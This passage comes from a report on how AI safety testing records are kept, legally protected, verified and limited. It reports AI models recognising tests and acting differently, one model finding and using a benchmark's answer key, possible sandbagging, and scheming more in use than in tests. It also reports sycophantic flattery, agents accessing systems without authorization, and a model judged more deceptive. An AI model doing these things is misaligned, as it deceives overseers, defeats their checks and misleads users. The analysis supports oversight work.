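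Keeping a report confidential doesn't fully remove the First Amendment problem. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children. The state argued that the reports would stay confidential, but the court held that the First Amendment still applied because businesses had to create the reports and give opinions in them. Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could face the same objection, though New York and Illinois ask only for a summary of assessments the developer has already made. A subpoena for existing transcripts is much safer for the state because it doesn't make the company say anything new.

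### Testing run through lawyers

If Tamarack's lawyers hire the adversarial testers and receive the results, the company could argue that attorney-client privilege protects the file. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that this privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the lawyers can give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. Tamarack could withhold a memo about whether the safeguard flaw made the company liable, but an official could still ask its engineers whether they found a flaw.

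A separate rule protects material that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Capital One relied on this rule after a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans in 2019. The bank's outside lawyers had arranged for a security firm to investigate, and customers who sued wanted the firm's report. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank already had a contract with the firm for this kind of work and would have needed a similar report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

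Regulators could make the same argument about most safety tests. Tamarack promised 100 hours of adversarial testing in its framework and used the results to decide on release, so the tests were ordinary business. The argument would be weaker if Tamarack ran two sets of tests. After a 2013 data breach, the retailer Target had one team investigate for business reasons and another help its lawyers, and a court protected most of the second team's work. Tamarack could likewise openly run the mild tests in its framework and commission the most aggressive ones through its lawyers. A legislature could prevent this by listing the tests and records it requires, regardless of who commissions the tests.

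EU law gives companies less protection. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that communications with in-house lawyers are not privileged in Commission investigations. Privilege covers advice from independent lawyers qualified in the European Economic Area, if it is connected with the client's rights of defense. The AI Office could probably obtain a memo from Tamarack's own general counsel.

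### Facts and admissions

EU law also limits the questions regulators can ask. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a case about a suspected plastics cartel, the Court of Justice held that a company must answer the Commission's factual questions and hand over documents, even if these help to prove that it broke the law. But the Commission may not force the company to admit the infringement, because the Commission has to prove it. This rule rests on a company's general right to defend itself, so it very probably applies under the AI Act as well.

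The AI Office could therefore ask Tamarack which checkpoints it tested, why it stopped the run after 80 questions, and who had seen the 50 correct answers before release. It could not require Tamarack to answer "Did you release the model knowing that your testing broke Article 55?" Questions about motive are harder to classify. In *Orkem*, the court annulled some questions about the purpose of the company's actions because the answers could have amounted to a confession.

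Regulators can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring developers to write down their reasons at the time. The model reports required by the EU's Code of Practice already contain such reasons, so the AI Office doesn't have to demand them during an investigation.

American companies have no comparable protection, because the US privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to people. An employee of Tamarack could refuse to give testimony that might incriminate her, but she couldn't use that privilege to withhold the company's files.

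### The incentive not to write things down

Even under these rules, a duty to hand over testing records can lead a company to test less or write more vaguely, because a candid record can be the best evidence against the company.

Suppose Tamarack's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster followed by a $500 million lawsuit. Without a test record, the victims would have a 30% chance of winning. The company's average loss is then:

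1/1,000 × 30% × $500 million = $150,000

Now suppose Tamarack runs another test, finds a danger and partly fixes it, which halves the chance of a disaster. If the record shows that staff knew about the remaining danger, the victims' chance of winning might rise to 80%:

1/2,000 × 80% × $500 million = $200,000

The public is twice as safe, but the company's expected legal bill has risen by $50,000. The company would still have reasons to run the test, because it could suffer damage to its reputation, a jury might view the fix favorably, and a court may hold missing records against it. But a lawyer who considers only liability could reasonably advise against the test.

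The state laws' good-faith defense for false statements about risk may strengthen this incentive. Tamarack's biosecurity lead created evidence that could defeat this defense when she objected in writing to the company's conclusion. The New York and Illinois acts also preserve remedies under other laws, so a company that obeys them can still be sued for negligence.

In other industries, this fear has changed what people write. In 2008, General Motors gave employees a presentation that discouraged dozens of words in documents about vehicle problems and suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The presentation became public in 2014, when regulators fined the company $35 million for taking too long to report a faulty ignition switch linked to many deaths.

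The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people about how companies respond to data breaches. They found in 2023 that lawyers, hoping to preserve privilege, often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who could see the investigators' findings. The interviews don't measure how many later breaches resulted. But a testing law should avoid creating the same problem, where the engineers who could fix a weakness may never read about it.

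### Possible remedies

A safe harbor would reduce or remove penalties for a developer that reports a bad result promptly and acts on it. Since the 1990s, the EPA has offered companies lower penalties for finding, reporting and correcting their own violations. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied this program in 2008 and found that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had immunity from prosecution or if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This suggests leniency works best alongside a real chance of getting caught. For AI, the protection would have to end if the developer released the model without addressing the danger, since otherwise a developer could avoid penalties just by reporting it.

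The EPA had earlier made a temporary offer to companies that had not reported evidence that a chemical posed a substantial risk, even though they were required to. In 1991, it set fixed fines for late reports and capped each company's total at $1 million. This predictable penalty was enough to get companies to hand over more than 10,000 studies and reports, many of which the agency had evidently never seen.

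New York and Illinois provide for internal-use summaries to be filed confidentially, which protects developers from competitors and journalists but doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from demanding the company's own copy. Congress went further for aircraft accidents. It barred parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in damages suits, though the underlying facts remain available. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's written analysis while keeping test transcripts available to victims.

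Privileged documents need a different rule because, in most US courts, a company that voluntarily shows one to a regulator loses the privilege against everyone else. Congress made an exception for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors and still withhold them from private plaintiffs. State legislators could try to give AI developers the same protection, but only Congress could reliably make it apply in federal court.

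Legislators can also fine developers for skipping tests. In the example above, a $1 million fine would cancel Tamarack's $50,000 incentive to skip the test if the company had at least a 5% chance of getting caught. The EU can already impose such fines, but the states can do so only where the developer has committed to the test in its own framework.

Fines do little about vague notes, since it is hard to prove that an engineer meant more than she wrote. Automatically logging every prompt and answer helps more, because the record doesn't depend on the wording of an engineer worried about a lawsuit. If the transcripts survive, investigators can judge the danger for themselves, even when the accompanying memo contains only the phrase "further work recommended".

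## What can test records fail to show?

Even a complete and honest test record covers only what a model did during testing. Rare failures may not have come up, the testers may not have tried hard enough, and the model may act differently with real users. The record also omits dangers that nobody thought to test for. If Tamarack kept every transcript, note and abandoned run and gave them all to the AI Office, officials could check the company's calculations and reasoning, but they would still have to judge how well the results predict what the model will do after release.

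### Rare failures

Tamarack's testers send the finished model 300 requests for help with a toxin, and it refuses every one. It could still have a failure rate above zero, because 300 tries may be too few to reveal a rare failure. If the model gives dangerous help in 1% of tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A model that fails 1% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one out of 20 tests of 300 tries each. Statisticians working at 95% confidence reject a failure rate if it would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so 300 tries without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not lower ones. For other test lengths, dividing three by the number of tries gives the approximate limit.

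A 1% failure rate is high if people can keep trying. Someone who makes 100 independent tries has this chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

A model can score perfectly on 300 requests even if a patient user would probably defeat it in an afternoon. Longer tests give stronger assurance, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tries.

| Tries without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate | Expected successes in 1 million tries at that rate |
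|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | 63% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 1% | 100 |

A developer can run 30,000 automated tests fairly cheaply but can't recruit that many novices for a laboratory trial. If 30 novices used Tamarack's model and all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 10%.

#### Why attackers do better than random tries

These calculations treat each request as a random draw, but attackers choose their requests. Suppose one wording in 10,000 always gets past the model's safeguards. The failure rate for randomly chosen wordings is then 0.01%, and a test of 300 has a 97% chance of finding no failures. Even an accurate measurement of that rate would not show how often attackers succeed, because an attacker who discovers the wording can use it every time and share it with others.

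Attackers can also learn from each refusal and continue for months after the testers have stopped. Testers' requests often repeat the same ideas in different words. If Tamarack's 300 requests were ten ideas, each worded 30 ways, and the wording made no difference, the company has only ten independent results. Even if all ten failed, about a quarter of such ideas could still work.

Monitoring can reduce the danger. If Tamarack detects and bans a user after 20 suspicious requests, that user's chance of success at a 1% failure rate falls from 63% to 18%. Monitoring doesn't help with an open model running on someone else's computer, where the developer can't see the requests.

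Adversarial testing is closer to a real attack than testing on sampled requests is, because the testers search for weaknesses. But no formula converts 100 hours of failed attacks into a failure rate, because nobody knows how the testers compare with the people who will attack the model later.

### Abilities that testers didn't draw out

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 result from Govind Pimpale and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, when testers did little to bring out its ability, and 62.2% when they did much more.

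METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, treats its own measurements as lower bounds on what a model can do. It measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. For two of the models, its staff spent two to three engineer-weeks adjusting the surrounding software, and they still don't claim to have found the maximum.

Model rankings seem to change less than scores do when elicitation differs. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* describes a 2026 comparison by Ndzomga of 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. When the harness changed, predictions of a model's exact score got worse, but the order of the models stayed stable. A stable order helps a customer choose between two products, but it is less useful for a safety threshold, which a developer normally sets at a fixed score.

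Even a record that lists every prompt and tool can't show what other methods would have achieved. An official who reads in Tamarack's file that the company tried three prompts and no extra training wouldn't know how a fourth prompt or a week of training would have changed the 40% score.

The format of a test can also hide an increase in ability, as OpenAI's version of the virology test may have done. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) predicts that multiple-choice questions will misstate chemical, biological and cyber risks. Its experiments measured other properties as stand-ins for these risks, so this is still a hypothesis, but it matters to any developer that, like Tamarack, relies on written exams.

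No amount of testing can prove that a model has no undiscovered capabilities, so developers need a rule for when to stop. A sensible rule is to try at least as hard to draw out capabilities as the attackers they are worried about would. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on whether they justify their efforts this way, and gives one developer 75%. That company's framework lists methods such as fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools and having several agents work together, and it bases the level of effort on the resources attackers would have. The assessors wanted to know what resources the company had assumed. Matching a government laboratory would take far more testing than matching a lone amateur.

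Even a generous testing effort becomes outdated, because people keep inventing better tools and prompts after release. The same weights can become more useful to an attacker a year later. A developer can retest a closed model and restrict it if necessary, but it must decide whether to release an open model's weights when it knows least about what others will build.

### Models that recognize tests

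All of these estimates rest on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. That assumption has become doubtful because models can often tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The term doesn't imply that a model is conscious. A model may classify a situation as a test just because a question is unusually neatly structured, or because a company's files all seem to concern one ethical dilemma.

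In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine frontier models to tell them apart. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The best model scored 0.83, meaning that, given a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. People scored 0.92. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best model reached 0.95.

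*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Google's rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

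The two teams used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress. Li and colleagues also chose the questions that worked best for each model, to find out how well it could recognize tests when asked. They treat the results as an upper limit on how well models do this without being asked.

The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In a separate experiment, six models rated genuine coding sessions, and they gave those involving Gemini models an average of 0.60, where 1 means certainly a test. The questions themselves may have made the models suspicious. But if a model does suspect a test in much of its ordinary work, its good behavior under suspicion will partly carry over to real users.

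#### What models do without being asked

Evidence from developers suggests that models recognize some tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects several such findings. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in its models' internal activity on about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In one alignment test in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, the model voiced its suspicion in only about 9% of transcripts.

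When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its capability scores can be distorted as well as its safety scores. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Its score on those questions therefore overstated its research ability. A model could also underperform on purpose, which would mislead a regulator most on a test of dangerous knowledge.

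Researchers disagree about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, the testing company that examined GPT-5.3-Codex, studied this by altering a model's reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that it affected the behavior. Training against covert behavior had reduced it but had also made the model more aware of its situation, so some of the improvement may exist only in tests.

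Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Nayan and colleagues found in the same year that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. The effect of recognizing a test probably depends on the model and the behavior. A high recognition score is a reason to check whether a safety result holds outside tests, but it does not prove that the result is wrong.

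*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 Anthropic document in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test. The refusal was more informative than a confident pass would have been, but it left the developer without the assessment it had sought.

#### Why more of the same testing doesn't help

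Vishwarupe and colleagues give an invented example of how badly a test could mislead. A developer is willing to release a model that schemes against its users in up to 10% of relevant cases. In tests, the rate is 5%, so the model passes. But suppose other evidence indicates that the model schemes 20 percentage points less often in tests than in use. The rate in use is then:

5% + 20 points = 25%

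The model is two and a half times over the limit, and every number in the test record is correct.

They also prove that an average score can't reveal such a gap. One model might misbehave in none of the runs that look like tests and all of the runs that look like real use, while another misbehaves in half of each. If the evaluator mixes the two kinds of run equally, both models average 50%, however many runs there are. To find the gap, the evaluator has to give the model the same tasks in both settings and compare the results. This is difficult when a task has no realistic version. For example, nobody can observe how a model behaves in a real attempt to release a toxin, and a staged attempt is still a test.

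#### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road. When the US Environmental Protection Agency exposed the scheme in September 2015, it said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory results were accurate, but regulators could not have learned from them what the cars emitted on the road.

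Volkswagen employees wrote the software to deceive regulators, whereas an AI developer may neither intend nor notice that its model behaves better in tests. Ordinary training can produce this difference if it rewards good behavior mainly in situations that resemble tests. A regulator who found such a difference would therefore have much weaker grounds for accusing the developer of fraud.

A gap between behavior in tests and behavior in normal use is also harder to find in an AI model than in a car. Researchers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen's cars by driving them with portable measuring equipment on board, and any long drive would have produced roughly the same result. A dangerous act by an AI model may occur once in 100,000 conversations, most of which are private. Investigators eventually found Volkswagen's instructions in the cars' software, but a model's weights contain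 no line of code that specifies what to do during a test. Researchers can detect some signs in a model's internal activity that it recognizes a test, as Anthropic did, but this requires access that outsiders usually lack.

### Problems nobody tested for

Tests can miss harm they were not designed to detect, even when a model behaves the same way in tests and in use. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company's checks missed the problem.

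OpenAI had combined several changes to the model, each of which had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One change added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings probably made the model more agreeable.

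The automated evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The trial suggested that users liked the update, but this was weak evidence of safety because users may like being flattered. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy before a launch. It relied on the favorable results over the testers' impressions.

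The rollout began on 24 April and reached all users the next day. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that a small trial had missed reached a very large number of people within two days.

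A complete record of these tests would have included a warning, because the testers had said they were uneasy. But a regulator reading the file before launch would have seen a vague impression alongside several good scores, and had little basis for overruling the company. OpenAI concluded that "our evals won't catch everything" and promised to block future launches over behavior problems, even when the evidence was only qualitative.

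Sycophancy is not a catastrophic risk as the state laws define it, and OpenAI points out that it tests more extensively for known frontier risks such as cyberattacks. That offers some reassurance about known dangers, but a developer is unlikely to have an extensive test for a danger it hasn't yet imagined. Three days of harm may be tolerable when a chatbot flatters its users, but not when a model helps people make weapons.

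#### Harm before release

Tests run around release also come too late to prevent harm that a model does while it is still inside the company. The Hugging Face hack was one such case. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed other cases in which AI agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization, and it paused training of its most advanced models (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An experimental OpenAI model had also accessed a database belonging to Australia's health system.

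A model that a developer uses internally before release may have weaker safeguards than the released version, and more access to the developer's systems than any customer would give it to theirs. Even a thorough report dated the day of release doesn't assure a regulator that this earlier use was safe unless the developer also tested the model before its staff began using it.

### Who chooses the tests, and how long they take

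Developers mostly choose which tests to run, what counts as a bad result and when to stop. An honest record shows these choices, but readers still have to judge whether they were good.

The rule for combining results can matter as much as the tests. Suppose Tamarack runs three independent tests for a dangerous ability, and each has a 70% chance of detecting it in a model that has it. Tamarack could treat the model as dangerous if any test is positive, or only if all three are:

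Any positive: 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

All positive: 0.7³ ≈ 34%

With the same tests and transcripts, Tamarack would catch nearly every dangerous model under the first rule and miss about two-thirds of them under the second. But the second rule would restrict fewer harmless models. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, Tamarack would restrict 27% of them under the first rule and 0.1% under the second. The right balance depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one, and a company that earns money from releases may weigh this differently from the public.

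Time pressure can limit what testers find. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers of its o3 model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, said testers had six months and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation.

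Automation can explain part of the change, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It helps less with tests that depend on human ingenuity. METR's two to three engineer-weeks of adjustments would fit into a testing period of less than a week only if several engineers worked in parallel. A tester with only a few days will tend to use the methods she already has, so a short deadline makes weak elicitation more likely and a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

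#### The resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced in October 2026 that he had left the company after three and a half years. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) summarizes his complaint as being about culture, not a missing rule. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called his former colleagues smart and hardworking but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believed was needed. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A week later, he told NPR that the company's "culture is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

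OpenAI said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson added that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Robinson's criticism deserves weight because few people knew OpenAI's test records better. He was concerned that a company can produce a report for every launch and still move too fast to act carefully on what its staff learn. Readers could not have judged from those 12 reports alone whether this was happening at OpenAI. He was not accusing the company of falsifying its records, and his published remarks don't establish that it cut short any particular test.

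### What imperfect tests can establish

The week before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI canceled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model had become less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and for telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI had promised to treat behavioral problems like these as grounds for blocking a launch. The company made the decision just before its annual developer conference, when it had an obvious commercial reason to announce a new model.

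Tests are much better at proving danger than safety. If Tamarack's model gives a tester correct instructions for a toxin in even one of 300 tries, it can give those instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues make the same point about test recognition. They argue that a gap between tests and use weakens a claim about how often a model does something, but not the claim that it can do it. A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a weak test has even more reason for concern, because better elicitation could only reveal more.

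Clean results are also useful for ruling out common failures. If a model gave dangerous help in 10% of random tries, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Cheap tests can therefore screen out the worst models quickly, leaving expensive experts to look for rare failures. Repeating the same test on each new version can also reveal a sudden change, even if nobody fully trusts the score itself.

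Suppose that 20 out of every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The test would catch 12 of the 20. Eight of the 88 models that passed would be dangerous, so a model that passed would have about a 9% chance of being dangerous, down from 20% before the test. If developers abandoned the test because it misses 40% of dangerous models, they would release all 20 instead of eight. But if they treated a pass as proof of safety, they might also skip the safeguards that could have contained those eight.

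## How can anyone prove that the tested model is the released one?

A regulator who relies on a test record needs proof that nobody has changed the record since the test and that the model it describes is the one people use. Developers can cheaply prove that a record is unchanged, using methods that other industries have used for decades. Proving that the model is the same is easy for an open model, because anyone can download the weights and compare them. It is much harder for a closed model, because the developer controls the computers that run it. Special hardware and new kinds of cryptographic proof could help, but public trials of these methods have mostly used small or old models.

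| Method | What it can prove | Where it stands | Could a regulator require it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A file hasn't changed since the developer lodged its hash | Routine for files of any size | Yes |
| Append-only log with outside timestamps | An entry existed by a certain date, and nobody has altered it since | Routine for website security certificates | Yes |
| Test inside secure hardware | A particular model got a particular result on a particular test | Trial with a small Google model on one chip | Only as a trial |
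| Answering customers from secure hardware | A particular answer came from the tested model | University prototype with an 8-billion-parameter model | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Either of the last two, without trusting a chipmaker | Research on models with tens of billions of parameters | No |

### Lodging a hash before release

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the fingerprint is 64 characters long, whether the file is a one-line email or two terabytes of model weights. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same one.

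Suppose Tamarack calculates the hashes of its final weights and its test logs on the morning of release and sends them to the AI Office. At one gigabyte per second, hashing two terabytes of weights takes about 33 minutes. The files stay with Tamarack, and officials can't work backward from a hash to the weights. Three years later, an inspector visits the company, recalculates both hashes and compares them with the ones Tamarack sent. If the hash of the logs matches, nobody has edited a transcript since release. If it doesn't, the logs have changed, but the inspector can't tell from the hash what changed or whether the change was deliberate.

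Cryptographers call this a commitment, because Tamarack fixes the content now and can reveal it later. If a file is short, however, someone may be able to work out its contents from the hash. For example, if Tamarack lodged the hash of a file containing only its exam score, an official could hash every score from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. Tamarack can prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

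A developer can also commit to many files at once and later reveal only some of them. Tamarack would hash each of 100,000 transcripts, then hash those hashes in pairs, repeating until only one remained. It could later prove that a transcript belonged to the original set by showing that transcript and 17 other hashes, which total about half a kilobyte. An inspector could therefore check a random sample while the other transcripts, and any dangerous answers in them, stayed secret.

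Comparing hashes of the weights would also show an official that Tamarack tested a different version from the one it released. Its toxin exam used a checkpoint from 19 days before release, so the hash in the test log wouldn't match the hash of the released weights. The official couldn't tell from the hashes how different the two versions were, because altering one weight changes the hash as thoroughly as 19 days of training. Tamarack would have to rerun the exam on the final weights or explain why the old result still applied.

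### What matching hashes miss

Even if its weights stay the same, a model can behave differently after a change to its system prompt, filters or surrounding software, as GPT-6.2 Astra did with a different harness. Tamarack could lodge hashes of these parts too. But companies change them often, sometimes within hours of discovering a problem, and a regulator wouldn't want to slow down an urgent fix. Having developers log each change would make more sense than forbidding changes. Even with a complete log, a model that searches the web could behave differently next month because it will retrieve different pages.

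Updating or compressing a model's weights changes their hash. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, a process called quantization, to make it cheaper to run. The compressed model may behave almost identically to the original or noticeably worse, but comparing the hashes doesn't show which.

An inspector who hashes a file on Tamarack's disk also can't tell whether the public service runs that file, because Tamarack could keep the tested model in storage and run another one. Officials can check by sending the same prompts many times to both the stored model and the public service, then comparing the answers statistically. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's published weights.

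For a closed model, officials would need access to the stored copy, and the European Commission can demand that access for an evaluation. Comparing the two models works best when they differ in most of their answers. It could easily miss a version that differs only in its answers about toxins, unless officials thought to ask about toxins.

Finally, a hash can reveal changes to a log only if they are made after the developer lodges the hash. Suppose that, the night before release, Tamarack deleted the logs of the abandoned run that had no refusal training, then lodged a hash of the remaining logs. The hash would match those logs, so checking it would not reveal the deletion.

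### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An append-only log makes late deletions harder to hide. Each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry changes every hash after it. If Tamarack keeps the only copy, it can still remove an entry and rebuild the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a recent hash from the log.

The technology for this already exists. Since 1995, the company Surety has published hashes in the classified section of the New York Times, so a customer could backdate a document only by altering newspapers in libraries around the world. Online timestamping services now sign a hash together with the date and time. In the EU, courts must presume that a "qualified" electronic timestamp is accurate and that the data hasn't changed since, unless someone proves otherwise.

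Website security relies on similar logs. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine websites, and created a false one for Google. Engineers responded by setting up public logs of certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that aren't in them. It checks automatically every time someone visits a site. Under a comparable rule for AI, apps would refuse to connect to a model whose hash wasn't in a public log.

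A log can also reveal tests that a developer would rather not report, if the developer records each test before it starts. Tamarack's testing program could log the checkpoint, the name of the exam and the number of questions, and have an outside service timestamp the entry before the first question. When staff stopped the run after 80 questions, the log would show that the test started but never finished, and the AI Office could ask why. Since 2005, leading medical journals have used this approach by requiring researchers to register clinical trials before enrolling patients. Tamarack could still run the exam on a computer outside the logging system, but several employees would probably have to know about it.

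Regulators could require both methods now, since neither is experimental or expensive. The timing matters more than the technology, because hashes obtained through a Commission information request two years after release would reveal only later changes to the files. The EU's Code of Practice would be a natural place to set an earlier deadline, because signatories already send a model report by the time a model goes on the market. In the US states, a developer could promise in its framework to lodge hashes before release, and the attorney general could then enforce that promise.

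### Running the test inside secure hardware

With only hashes and logs, the developer still reports its own score. Secure hardware can sign a result that the developer can't edit. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the machine's owner can't read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip uses to sign an attestation, a certificate listing the hashes of the software running inside the enclave.

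*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to connect such a certificate to a safety test. The developer and an auditor each check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted questions and scoring program. Neither side sees the other's files. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of all these files. The signed statement goes into a public log.

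After release, the design has the developer answer customers from a second enclave, which looks up the logged hash and shuts down if the weights it receives don't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model. A customer or an official could then check the model's identity without visiting the developer.

The team, at the University of Cambridge, built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their Amazon enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs AI models, so it produced only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. According to their price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much in the enclave. Their headline figure of 21.7 matches the cost of an ordinary processor without an enclave.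 They expect enclaves with GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

They also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the GPU, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Schnabl and colleagues let the enclave certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, so that a test of one can stand in for a test of the other. That is risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because Tamarack could test a compressed model that falls just below its danger threshold and release an original that exceeds it, with every signature still valid.

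#### Trials between organizations

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes the first trial between a developer and a government institute, run by Anthropic, the UK's AI institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. To avoid exposing real secrets, the three organizations used GPT-2, an open model from 2019, and only five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what the computer should do.

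OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* describes another project, with the research group EleutherAI, in which outsiders used the same software, PySyft, to examine a training dataset that wasn't public.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind allowed a double-blind test of one of its models, in which Google couldn't see the questions and the evaluators couldn't see the weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) called it the first such evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model. One evaluator, AVERI, a nonprofit that develops methods for auditing AI companies, used unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate set of questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

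The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest in a family that Google had released the year before, and it fitted on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its questions. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned nothing about how safe the model was. The trial did show that the method can work between real organizations.

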